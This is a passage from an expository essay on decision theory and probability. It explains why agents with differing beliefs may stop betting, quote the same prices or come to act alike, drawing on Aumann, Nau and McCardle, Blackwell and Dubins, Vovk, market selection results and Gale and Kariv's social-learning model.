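Agent 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and agent 2's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Suppose x is 3. Agent 1 gives outcome 1 a probability of 2/3, and agent 2 gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3. If neither thinks about the other, they bet. They still bet if they think one step ahead. Agent 1 knows that x is 3 or 4, and agent 2 would favour outcome 2 in either case, so agent 1 seems to learn nothing from agent 2's willingness to bet.

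Further thought does stop them. At x = 1, agent 2 would know the number and refuse. If agent 1 had seen {1, 2}, it could therefore infer from agent 2's acceptance that x was 2, where outcome 2 is three times as likely, and would refuse. Likewise, agent 1 would refuse at x = 5, so agent 2 would refuse after seeing {4, 5}. The bet could then go ahead only at x = 3, where the outcomes are equally likely and neither side has an advantage, so agents with even a slight dislike of risk would decline.

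The agents would decline to bet whatever they had seen, so their refusals give no information about what they saw. Agent 1 still thinks outcome 1 has a probability of 2/3, and agent 2 still thinks it is 1/3. An onlooker who took the lack of betting as a sign of agreement would be mistaken, even though these two agents share a prior.

### What a price measures

So far the agents' odds have stood in for their beliefs. That works if an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent in every state, but usually it isn't. Suppose someone gives rain a probability p, and values an extra dollar at m if it rains and at n if it stays dry. Buying a very small ticket at a price of q per dollar gains 1 − q in the rain and loses q in the dry. The buyer is indifferent when

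p × m × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × n × q,

which gives q = pm / (pm + (1 − p)n). This is the buyer's risk-neutral probability of rain. It equals p only if m and n are equal (or if the buyer is certain about the weather).

Suppose a farmer thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but will be twice as rich if it rains. If the farmer's utility is the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the farmer in rain as in dry weather, so the farmer's risk-neutral probability of rain is 1/3. The farmer therefore prices a bet that pays $1 if it rains at 33 cents. A bookmaker who took that price for the farmer's belief would be wrong, even though the farmer answered honestly and no one can make a Dutch book against the farmer alone.

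Kadane and Winkler studied this effect in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012), a book-chapter version of work they published in 1988. They compared lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to get an expert to reveal a probability. All three work if the expert's utility is linear in money. If it isn't, but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while the other two methods work only in the limit as the payments become very small. An expert with nonlinear utility and an outside stake may report the wrong probability under any of the three. The payoff 1 − (a − S)², which led an agent to pick its exact posterior, has the same weakness. If paid in small amounts, it would lead the farmer to pick 1/3.

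In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) tried to derive a common prior from the absence of arbitrage instead of assuming one. On their account, a player who chooses one action over another has in effect accepted a bet that pays the difference between the two actions' payoffs. An outsider can combine such bets across players. The players are jointly coherent if no combination that is riskless for the outsider loses them money as a group in the outcome they reach.

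Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution known to all the players, then privately tells each player what to do, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Jointly coherent players therefore act as if they had a common prior. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) extends the argument to players who are also unsure of each other's attributes.

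Both papers assume that a dollar is equally valuable to a player in every state. *Research Summary*, by Nau, explains that without that assumption the players still appear to have a common prior, but it is a risk-neutral distribution, and their actual beliefs will generally differ.

### Two traders and the weather

Different beliefs can produce identical odds. Suppose A and B each have logarithmic utility and $1,000 whether or not it rains. They have seen the same forecasts and know that neither has private evidence, so neither treats the other's offers as evidence about the weather. A still gives rain a probability of 0.5, and B gives it 0.8.

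An agent with logarithmic utility divides its money between the two states in proportion to its beliefs. A therefore puts $500 on rain and $500 on dry weather, and B puts $800 on rain and $200 on dry weather. Together they put $1,300 of their $2,000 on rain, so supply meets demand when a ticket that pays $1 if it rains sells for 65 cents. At that price, B buys about 659 tickets from A.

| Agent | Belief in rain | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it stays dry | Risk-neutral probability of rain |
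|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before trading | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.50 |
| A after trading | 0.5 | $769 | $1,429 | 0.65 |
| B before trading | 0.8 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.80 |
| B after trading | 0.8 | $1,231 | $571 | 0.65 |

A will now be poorer if it rains, so A values a dollar in that case more highly and wants a higher price for giving one up. B will be poorer if it stays dry and no longer wants to pay more than 65 cents for a ticket on rain. Both now quote the same price, so an outsider can't profit by trading with them. Yet neither has changed its mind about the weather. Each expects to end up with about $1,099, although together they will have exactly $2,000.

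In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) compare trade to heat flowing between bodies until their temperatures match. When agents can bet on every state without friction, they trade until their risk-neutral probabilities, which mix belief with value, are equal. Kadane and Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable" because it makes agents' true beliefs especially hard to find out. Nau and McCardle saw less of a problem, because they think economics needs only the mixture that trade reveals. But that mixture isn't enough to tell whether beliefs converge, since agents with different beliefs can have the same risk-neutral probabilities.

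Two agents can make the same trade as A and B without disagreeing about the chance of rain. Say an ice-cream seller and an umbrella seller both put it at 65 per cent. The ice-cream seller will have $769 if it rains and $1,429 if it doesn't, and the umbrella seller will have $1,231 if it rains and $571 if it doesn't. If both have logarithmic utility, the ice-cream seller will buy 659 tickets on rain from the umbrella seller at 65 cents each, and both will have $1,000 whatever the weather. The number of tickets and the price are the same as when A and B bet on their disagreement, so an onlooker who sees only the trade can't tell that the two sellers agree and are insuring themselves.

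An onlooker who knew B's utility function and wealth could infer B's belief of 0.8. Nau and McCardle think this knowledge is generally impractical, if not impossible, to obtain. They add that when agents' odds move together through trade, "learning would be indistinguishable from hedging".

Changes in price are more informative than the price itself. Suppose that after A and B have traded, they see a new forecast that both consider twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Each doubles its odds on rain, so A moves from 50 to 67 per cent and B from 80 to 89 per cent. Their shared price rises from 65 to 79 cents, although they trade no more tickets. Milgrom and Stokey proved that, under their conditions, a change in relative prices doesn't depend on the traders' tastes, wealth or priors. Even when the news is private, there is an equilibrium in which the price change reveals the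 traders' combined evidence.

This partly answers the critic who said that nobody can separate belief from value by watching behaviour. Traders who agree on what the signals mean, and who have finished an earlier round of trade, can learn each other's evidence from a change in price without knowing each other's values. But they apply that evidence to the beliefs they already have, so A and B are still 22 percentage points apart after the forecast.

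Even the odds need not match exactly when agents quote one price for buying and another for selling. If one agent will buy a ticket on rain at 55 cents and sell at 70, and another will buy at 65 and sell at 80, an outsider can't make a sure profit, because any price from 65 to 70 cents falls within both ranges. Arbitrage becomes possible only when the ranges don't overlap. *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Nau, 1999) gives an example in which one expert's upper limit is 0.4 and another's lower limit is 0.5. Nau and McCardle regard gaps between buying and selling prices as normal, because trading has costs and people's beliefs are often vague. Without such gaps, they observe, people would barter and gamble every time they happened to meet.

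### Acting as if they shared a prior

In an online debate about common priors, one defender accepted that a Dutch book against a group is less persuasive than one against a single agent, but argued that it still matters to agents who cooperate. If two of them disagree, they should already have bet with each other. Once they have made every profitable trade, a bookmaker will find nothing to exploit, and they will bet as if they shared a prior formed by mixing their separate beliefs.

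The rain example shows this. The price of 65 cents is the average of A's and B's beliefs, weighted by their equal wealth. When the forecast arrived, the price rose to 79 cents, exactly matching the probability that a single Bayesian who started at 65 per cent would have reached. A bookmaker who saw only their prices could treat A and B as one such agent.

But this single agent matches the prices A and B quote, not their beliefs. Suppose A and B equally dislike getting soaked, however rich they are, and each finds carrying an umbrella 60 per cent as unpleasant. Before the new forecast, B takes an umbrella and A does not, although both would quote 65 cents for a ticket on rain. Even their actions could fail to converge, because the bets changed how much they value money but not how much they value staying dry.

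The same defender suggested the weaker claim that two rational agents may have different priors but would come to agree after learning each other's. This can happen when one agent thinks the other knows something it doesn't, since it may then expect to do better by adopting the other's probabilities. But the absence of arbitrage doesn't imply that the agents will agree. A and B know each other's priors and have no arbitrage left between them, yet neither has found a reason to change its probabilities.

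Nau argues that if agents learn each other's probabilities by betting, then assuming they have a common prior means assuming they have already traded away the differences in their odds. Aumann's theorem would then be about risk-neutral probabilities. Nau also argues that Aumann's result and the no-trade theorem cover only the probabilities that agents hold today conditional on news that might arrive. The probabilities they hold tomorrow may differ from these and give them new reasons to trade. This objection matters for people but has less force against agents who always update by Bayes' rule, because after the news they adopt the probabilities they had planned to.

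The point about odds applies even to perfect Bayesians. When A and B settle their bet tomorrow evening, one day's weather will be weak evidence about whose probability was better. Over many days of betting, though, the worse forecaster would tend to lose money to the other.

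## Why unexploited forecasters must come to predict alike

Suppose two agents watch the same events, such as each day's weather, and repeatedly forecast what will happen next. They may start from different priors and never bet with each other. If their forecasts stay apart, an outsider who bets against both can win as much as they like from at least one of them, whatever the weather does. So if no outsider can win without limit from either agent, their forecasts must converge. This argument works without a common prior, but only if both agents observe the same events.

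### When Bayesians expect to agree

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem about shared observations in 1962. Unlike Aumann's agents, who have the same prior and see different evidence, theirs have different priors and see the same evidence. The theorem requires B's prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to A's, which means that A gives a positive probability to every event that B does. B then gives probability 1 to their forecasts merging, or growing ever closer as data accumulate. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents are certain that their forecasts will merge.

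The theorem covers forecasts of the whole infinite future. The distance between two agents is the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, follows two agents who watch tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After k heads in n tosses, one agent puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 9), and the other puts it at (k + 8)/(n + 9). Before the first toss, their forecasts are 11 and 89 per cent.

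In one simulation, the coin had a 65 per cent chance of landing heads. After 600 tosses, the agents' forecasts for the next toss differed by about one percentage point, but their probabilities for at least one event about the long-run share of heads still differed by 23 points. The 23-point gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. Merging takes longest for coins that hardly ever land heads, because the agent who began at 89 per cent thought such coins extremely unlikely.

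These two agents come to agree with each other, but not completely with someone who knows the coin. That person is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 65 per cent. Both agents spread their prior over every possible bias, so each gives probability zero to any exact figure, however many tosses they see. Their forecasts for the next toss still approach 65 per cent. (For the same reason, the theorem itself doesn't cover a coin with one fixed bias, although a different theorem shows that the two agents merge in that case too.)

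Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to prove Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Suppose A is certain that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads on every toss, and B is certain that it has a 50 per cent chance. They agree that B will pay A $9 for heads and A will pay B $11 for tails. A expects to gain 0.6 × $9 − 0.4 × $11 = $1 a toss, and B expects to gain 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1. If they repeat the bet forever, each is certain, by the law of large numbers, of winning an average of $1 a toss. But one's gain is the other's loss, so each is certain of an outcome to which the other gives probability zero, and neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

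The same reasoning works when forecasts change over time. Suppose B thinks there is some chance that the two agents' probabilities will differ by at least ε infinitely often. Each time they do, the agents can make a bet from which both expect to gain $1, and settle it before making the next one. No payment has to exceed $2/ε, so a version of the law of large numbers still applies. B is certain that it will profit on average if the disagreements never stop, and A is certain that B won't. B therefore gives positive probability to the disagreements continuing and B profiting on average, while A gives this event probability zero. That is impossible if B's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to A's, so in that case B must be certain that their forecasts will merge.

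B's certainty that their forecasts will merge doesn't guarantee that they will. In one of QuantEcon's exercises, one agent considers every value from 0 to 1/2 equally likely for a coin's probability of heads, and a second considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first is certain that their forecasts will merge, while the second thinks there is only an even chance. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the second agent's forecast probability of heads will approach 70 per cent, but the first agent's will never exceed 50 per cent.

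### Why absolute continuity is a strong assumption

When there are finitely many possibilities, absolute continuity requires only open-mindedness, because an agent can give each of them positive probability. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences of coin tosses, and no prior can give every one of them positive probability. Someone certain that a coin is fair gives positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses, but zero probability to every long-run share of heads other than one half.

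Miller and Sanchirico also point out that a prior over infinite sequences is equivalent to a list of forecasts for the next observation, with one entry for each possible history. An agent uses Bayes' rule to select the entry for the history it has seen, but the rule doesn't restrict what the entries are. If two agents filled in their lists at random, we wouldn't expect their entries for long histories to match. So Bayesian updating alone doesn't make forecasts merge. The agents' priors must already be alike in a way that absolute continuity guarantees.

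One way to ensure this is to have both agents choose from the same countable list of hypotheses and give each one a positive probability. Miller and Sanchirico object that this only moves the problem, because the agents would first have to agree on a list, and that would account for most of their later agreement.

Forecasts of the near future can merge under weaker conditions. Suppose two agents predict a series of independent measurements with the same amount of noise. One expects every measurement to average 0, while the other expects the nth to average 2/√n. QuantEcon shows that their forecasts for the next measurement, or for any fixed number of upcoming measurements, converge. But their forecasts for the infinite future never get any closer, because the small differences still to come always add up to enough to distinguish the two theories. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and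 Smorodinsky, 1996) studies a kind of merging that covers only near-future events and allows occasional lapses. Agents who care only about the next few observations may not need absolute continuity for their forecasts to merge.

### A bettor who profits from any disagreement

Another approach replaces the assumption about priors with a claim about betting losses. The statistician Philip Dawid called it "Jeffreys's law" in 1984, after Harold Jeffreys, who wrote in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as data accumulate. In its betting form, the law is that if two forecasters' predictions don't converge, at least one forecaster is open to unlimited losses. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) gives an explicit betting strategy for inflicting these losses.

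Suppose two forecasters, Kim and Lee, announce the chance of rain each morning. Kim's forecast is p and Lee's is q, and each will trade tickets on rain or dry weather at prices set by their own forecast. A bettor starts with $1 to bet against Kim and another $1 to bet against Lee, keeps the two accounts separate, and never risks more than an account holds.

Each morning the bettor picks a compromise between the forecasts,

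r = √(pq) / Z, where Z = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

Dividing by Z makes the compromise probabilities of rain and dry weather sum to one. The bettor then spends a share r of each account on rain tickets and the rest on dry tickets, as an agent with logarithmic utility and a belief of r would.

Kim's rain tickets cost p each, so if it rains, the account against Kim is multiplied by r/p, which equals √(q/p)/Z. The account against Lee is multiplied by r/q, which equals √(p/q)/Z. The square roots cancel when the two factors are multiplied, so the product of the accounts grows by a factor of 1/Z². If it stays dry, the factors are √((1 − q)/(1 − p))/Z and √((1 − p)/(1 − q))/Z, and the product again grows by a factor of 1/Z².

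Z is less than 1 whenever the forecasts differ, because √(pq) is at most the average of p and q, and √((1 − p)(1 − q)) is at most the average of 1 − p and 1 − q. These two averages sum to 1, and each square root equals its average only if p = q. The product therefore increases every day the forecasts differ, whatever the weather turns out to be.

If Kim always forecasts 60 per cent and Lee always forecasts 70, the compromise is about 65 per cent and Z² is about 0.989. On a wet day, the account against Kim grows by 8.6 per cent and the one against Lee shrinks by 6.9 per cent. On a dry day, the account against Kim shrinks by 12.9 per cent and the one against Lee grows by 16.1 per cent. Either way, the product of the two accounts rises by about 1.1 per cent. After 1,000 days it is about 63,700, so at least one account must have grown about 250-fold (roughly the square root of 63,700). The number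 of wet days determines which one.

| Wet days out of 1,000 | $1 used against Kim becomes | $1 used against Lee becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | a third of a cent | about $20 million |
| 650 | about $197 | about $323 |
| 700 | about $12 million | half a cent |

Losses on this scale are strong evidence against a forecaster. If Kim's forecasts gave the true chance of rain each day, the bets would be fair and the expected value of the account against Kim would stay at $1. The chance of the account holding $250 or more after 1,000 days would then be at most 1 in 250, because a larger chance would push the expected value above $1. The money doesn't have to be real. In Vovk's work, the bettor is an imaginary sceptic, and the size of the account measures how badly the forecasts have failed.

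The strategy also limits how often two unexploited forecasters can disagree by a given amount. An inequality in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2024) implies that the logarithm of the product of the two accounts rises each day by at least the square of the gap between the two forecasts. If neither account ever exceeds $100, the squared gaps sum to at most 2 ln 100, or about 9.2. Kim and Lee can then differ by ten percentage points or more on at most 921 days, however long they forecast.

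Convergence protects the forecasters only if it is fast enough. If the gap on day n is 0.1/√n, it shrinks to zero, but the squared gaps are 0.01/n, and their sum grows without limit. The product of the two accounts also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The accounts might take turns reaching new highs and then losing the money, but the bettor can keep some of the gains by setting aside a dollar each time the money in play in an account passes $2.

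### Losing money without making a mistake

A forecaster can use their own evidence perfectly and still lose. Suppose half of all days are wet and Kim, who has no other evidence, forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. Lee has a barometer that nobody else can see, and forecasts either 90 or 10 per cent. The weather Lee thinks more likely arrives nine days out of ten. Z² is then 0.8, so the product grows by a quarter every day. If that weather arrives on 27 of the first 30 days, $1 bet against Kim grows to about $7,100 and $1 bet against Lee shrinks to 11 cents.

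Neither Kim nor the bettor saw the barometer. The bettor won by using Lee's public forecasts, which Kim ignored. To avoid such losses, Kim would have to notice Lee's record and start following Lee's forecasts. This supports the commenter who argued that agents would use each other's choices as evidence. In this case, using that evidence also makes their forecasts converge. The convergence requires Kim to see Lee's forecasts, or actions that reveal them.

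Whether forecasters must converge also depends on how their errors are penalized. *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* (Dawid and Vovk, 2009) compares forecasters by their total penalties for error. If the penalty is the square of the error, and the events being forecast either happen or don't, then either two forecasters converge or a rival can outperform at least one of them by an unlimited margin.

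Unexploited forecasters may never come to predict alike if the penalty is the size of the error itself. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0. One forecaster always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Each has an expected error of 1/2 per toss. Any other forecast between 0 and 1 would have the same expected error, so even someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely has no reason to prefer a forecast of 1/2. A rival may get ahead for a while by luck but will almost surely never pull away for good, so the two forecasters can disagree completely forever.

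### Betting on the whole future

Vovk's 2024 paper extends the strategy to forecasts of the infinite future. The forecasters now sell tickets on every finite sequence of observations, such as three wet days followed by a dry one. Whenever their forecasts for the whole future differ by more than some threshold, the bettor chooses a period long enough that their forecasts for it also differ by that much. The bettor bets on the observations in that period, using the same kind of compromise as before, and waits until it is over. Each round multiplies the product of the accounts by at least a fixed factor. By dividing the money among versions of the strategy with ever smaller thresholds, the bettor can profit from any difference that keeps coming back.

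Either the forecasts converge in Blackwell and Dubins's strong sense, or the bettor becomes infinitely rich at the expense of at least one forecaster. This result holds for every possible sequence of observations, whereas Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows only that a Bayesian should expect convergence with probability 1. The forecasters don't have to be Bayesians, and their forecasts on different days don't have to be consistent with each other.

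Vovk gives an example in which two forecasters agree about everything except two events. Each forecaster gives one of these events a one-in-a-million chance, while the other forecaster considers that event impossible. Neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply, but the betting argument does. However, the betting argument sets no limit on how long convergence might take. Vovk says he knows of no result of this kind that does, and he considers finding one an important direction for research. For now, definite bounds like the 921 days exist only for forecasts of the next observation.

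### What the bettor can't do

The bettor's success doesn't show in advance which forecaster is wrong, and both can be, as in the row with 650 wet days. It also doesn't make anyone learn, since Lee could keep forecasting 70 per cent while losing millions. Jeffreys's law therefore supports a conditional version of the strong claim, in which two agents' forecasts converge if both avoid being beaten. An agent that can't change its forecasts, or doesn't care about the losses, can go on disagreeing forever.

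Agreement doesn't show that the forecasters are right, either. If Kim and Lee both forecast 60 per cent every day in a place where it rains on nine days out of ten, Z is 1 and this bettor makes no money, but someone with a better model of the weather could ruin them both.

The argument also depends on observations that settle the bets. Vovk considers forecasters who never learn for certain what happened, so a ticket is worth only what its seller will currently pay for it. If two such forecasters never change their forecasts, the bettor can only sell each ticket back for what it cost, and both accounts stay at $1 however far apart the forecasts are. Forecasters can disagree in this way about any hidden fact for which no evidence will ever turn up, which might include whether it rained on a particular day in prehistory.

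### Markets that improve while nobody learns

In a market, traders can act as the bettor themselves. Economists have long argued that traders with accurate beliefs will take money from those with inaccurate ones until prices reflect only the accurate beliefs, a claim known as the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, analyse a simple case in which all traders have logarithmic utility, are equally patient and never learn.

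The two weather traders A and B, who put the chance of rain at 50 and 80 per cent, fit this model if they trade every day and never change their minds. As before, the price of a rain ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. A wet day multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.5/0.8, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5/0.2. A Bayesian would update the odds between two hypotheses, that it rains on 50 per cent of days and that it rains on 80 per cent, in the same way. So the market price behaves like the forecast of a Bayesian who is learning about the weather, although neither trader is learning. If it rains on eight days out of every ten, A soon loses almost all of its wealth.

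| Days of trading | A's share of the wealth | B's share of the wealth | Price of a $1 ticket on rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 65 cents |
| 10 | 12.7% | 87.3% | 76 cents |
| 20 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 79 cents |
| 30 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 80 cents |

After 30 days the price is almost exactly right because A has run out of money. A still thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that opinion had converged on 80 per cent.

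Selection can also make prices worse. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days instead. The trader with the lower relative entropy survives. Relative entropy here is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the trader's probability for it. This is about 0.08 for A and 0.03 for B, so B ends up with nearly all the wealth. The price starts at 65 cents, five cents below the correct value, and ends at 80 cents, ten cents above it. In this model, selection can't make long-run prices more accurate than the most accurate trader's beliefs, but the starting price was more accurate because it averaged the beliefs of both traders.

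A trader's survival also depends on its patience. Blume and Easley calculate a survival index for each trader, which is the logarithm of the discount factor (the weight given to the next period relative to this one) minus the relative entropy. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days, so B is exactly right, but B has a discount factor of 0.75 and A has one of 0.95. In this model, B saves 75 per cent of its wealth each day and A saves 95 per cent. A's index is then about −0.24 and B's is about −0.29. B eventually vanishes because it spends too much of its wealth, and the price falls towards A's mistaken 50 cents.

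The general results don't depend on logarithmic utility. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and can bet on every state, only those whose beliefs are correct or merge with the truth survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation that can't be changed to benefit one trader without harming another. In such an allocation, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient Bayesians whose priors allow for the truth, those with more unknown quantities to learn make worse forecasts while they learn, and lose wealth to those with fewer.

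These results assume a complete market, in which traders can bet on every state. Suppose instead that the only ticket on sale pays $1 if the day is wet, whether from rain or snow. One trader thinks wet days will nearly always bring rain, and another thinks they will nearly always bring snow. Both put the chance of a wet day at 65 per cent, and neither trader's wealth depends on whether a wet day brings rain or snow. They cannot bet on their disagreement, so whoever is wrong loses no money by it.

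Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove a general version of this. When there are fewer independent securities than states, a trader could hold many different beliefs and still make the same trades at the same prices. Some of those beliefs never merge with the truth, so a trader's survival doesn't show that their beliefs are right.

Coury and Sciubba show that, in some incomplete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs can survive despite being less patient than a rival with correct beliefs. The trader's errors also affect prices, which would change if the trader adopted the correct beliefs. Real markets are incomplete because none lets traders bet on every possible future, so the market selection hypothesis is a weak reason to expect real traders' beliefs to converge.

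Prices are more accurate when traders pay attention to them. In the model in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, traders naively adjust their beliefs in response to prices. This makes the traders more accurate, and prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

### Beliefs about mathematics

Resistance to exploitation can also determine what agents believe about mathematics. Someone may know all the axioms of arithmetic and still not know the ten-billionth digit of π, because working it out takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence and revises them each day as a separate process proves more theorems. Traders may buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay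 limited. The reasoner must not be exploitable by any trader whose strategy a computer can carry out reasonably quickly.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists, although their algorithm is far too slow to use. Its probability for each sentence approaches a limit, which is 1 if the axioms prove the sentence and 0 if they refute it. If the limit for a provable sentence were below 1, a trader could keep buying underpriced tickets and collect when the proof appeared. Two such reasoners with the same axioms therefore come to agree about every sentence that the axioms prove or refute, even if they start with very different probabilities.

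The axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences, which are called undecidable. Each reasoner's limit for such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, and two reasoners can have different limits. No proof will ever settle a ticket on the sentence, so they can avoid exploitation without agreeing about it. However, each reasoner's limits for the sentence and its negation must sum to 1.

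## Why agents may come to act alike without believing alike

Kim and Lee announced their forecasts every morning, but agents who can only watch each other act usually learn much less, because many beliefs lead to the same action. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever they think rain is more likely than not will take one whether they put the chance of rain at 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

Economists who study how people learn from each other's choices have concluded that if two agents share a prior and a utility function, watching each other will bring their actions together, but their beliefs can differ permanently. Gale and Kariv (2003), in *Bayesian learning in social networks*, describe the result as uniformity of actions, "though not necessarily of beliefs".

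### Why the actions come together

In Gale and Kariv's model, each agent receives one private signal at the start. In every later round, each agent chooses an action and then sees what the other chose. An action's payoff depends on the facts and not on the other agent's choice, and neither agent observes any payoffs along the way. In the simplest version, the agents care only about the current round.

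The proof extends the copying argument used to show that beliefs become equal when each agent's action is to state its posterior. Whatever actions are available, an agent can repeat its own last choice or copy the other's, so its expected payoff never falls and can't stay below the other's. The two expected payoffs, averaged over all the signals the agents might have received, therefore approach the same limit.

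Suppose both agents have settled on an action. If agent 1 copied agent 2, it would do exactly as well on average as it does already. Whatever agent 1 knows, its own action is the best one given that knowledge, so copying can never do better. Copying can also never do worse, because that would lower the average. Agent 1 must therefore think agent 2's action is exactly as good as its own. If the two actions differ, both agents are indifferent between them.

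An agent whose action is to state its posterior is never indifferent between two numbers. With other actions, agents can be indifferent, and then they may act differently even though they share the same beliefs. Suppose the bank at the urn drops its ten-cent charge, A draws red, B draws blue, and an indifferent agent bets on the colour of its own ball. A bets on red and B on blue, so each can tell what the other drew. Both now think the two urns equally likely, so they are indifferent and keep betting on opposite colours forever.

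Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, rule out such ties by assuming that signals vary so finely that each particular initial belief has probability zero. The agents then eventually agree on which action is best. When there are only M possible combinations of signals, two agents settle within 2M rounds, and neither changes its action more than M times. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* credits this bound to Geanakoplos.

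The published proof of Gale and Kariv's theorem contained an error. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009) corrected it in *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus* and extended the result to agents who care about the future. Such an agent might choose an inferior action now to see how the other responds, but Rosenberg and colleagues proved that every motive for this kind of experiment eventually disappears. They amended the condition for one of their results in *Corrigendum to "Informational externalities and emergence of consensus"* (2024).

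### Buying the same ticket for different reasons

The nine-state example shows how beliefs can remain different. The states are equally likely, the event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. When the agents took turns announcing their probabilities for the event, both ended at 1/3.

This time the agents announce nothing. At each turn, a bank offers one agent a 25-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event has happened, and the other agent sees whether the first one buys. The bank pays out only after the agents have finished. Both agents care only about money and value every dollar equally, so each buys if its probability for the event is above 1/4.

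| Turn | Buyer's probability | States that the purchase rules out | States that announcing the probability would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | none | 4 |

In the original conversation, agent 2 could rule out state 4 at the third turn, because agent 1 would have announced a probability of 1 in that state. But here agent 1 buys the ticket at 1/3 and would also buy it at 1, so agent 2 learns nothing from the purchase. Agent 2 stays at 1/2, agent 1 stays at 1/3, and both buy a ticket at every turn from then on. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 is at 1/2 and that state 4 is false, but no action it would want to take can show agent 2 that state 4 is false.

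At a price of 40 cents, the same agents would come to share a belief. Agent 1 assigns probability 1/3 and declines the ticket, as it would in any of its cells. Agent 2, whose probability is 1/2, buys, which rules out states 5 to 9. Agent 1 then declines again. It would have bought in state 4, so agent 2 rules that state out, lowers its probability to 1/3, matching agent 1's, and stops buying.

At 40 cents, the agents' beliefs were on opposite sides of the price, so they acted differently. By the copying argument, this difference couldn't last, and it ended when one agent learned from the other. At 25 cents, they acted alike from the start, so they could keep acting alike without either learning anything more.

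### When the decisions are common knowledge

Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 reached a similar conclusion by generalising Aumann's theorem from probabilities to decisions. Their agents use the same rule to turn information into a decision, and the rule obeys a version of the sure-thing principle. This means that if an agent would make the same decision in each of several cells, it would also make that decision knowing only that it was in one of them.

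Suppose the agents use the same decision rule and their decisions are common knowledge. Let P be the cell of Aumann's common-knowledge partition that contains the true state. Agent 1 makes the same decision in each of its own cells inside P, so by the sure-thing principle the rule also gives that decision for someone who knows only P. The same is true of agent 2. Since the rule gives only one decision for P, the agents' decisions are equal.

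Agents who maximise expected utility with a common prior and the same utility function meet these conditions, provided they break ties the same way. An action that is best in every cell is also best on average over them. As Mossel and colleagues note, Sebenius and Geanakoplos proved the corresponding result for optimal actions.

In the 25-cent example, P is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Agent 1's remaining cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and it buys in both, so its decision is common knowledge. Its probability is 1/3 in the first cell and 1 in the second, so that probability isn't common knowledge and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to it.

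Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the proof relies on what an agent would do in a situation it could never be in. Agent 1 always learns whether the state is 4, so it can't know P and nothing more. A decision rule that covers only situations that can arise therefore doesn't specify an action for P. This is a serious problem for decision rules in general, but much less so for expected-utility maximisers, because a prior and a utility function determine the best action for any set of states, even one that could never be exactly what the agent knows.

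### How much an action reveals

Whether agents who act alike also believe alike depends largely on how many actions they can choose from. Suppose the bank sells one ticket at 25 cents and another at 40. Agent 1, whose probability is 1/3, would buy only the cheaper one, but in state 4 it would buy both. Seeing Agent 1 buy only one ticket, Agent 2 could rule out state 4, and the agents would agree. With more prices, an agent's choices distinguish more beliefs, and in the limit they reveal its exact probability.

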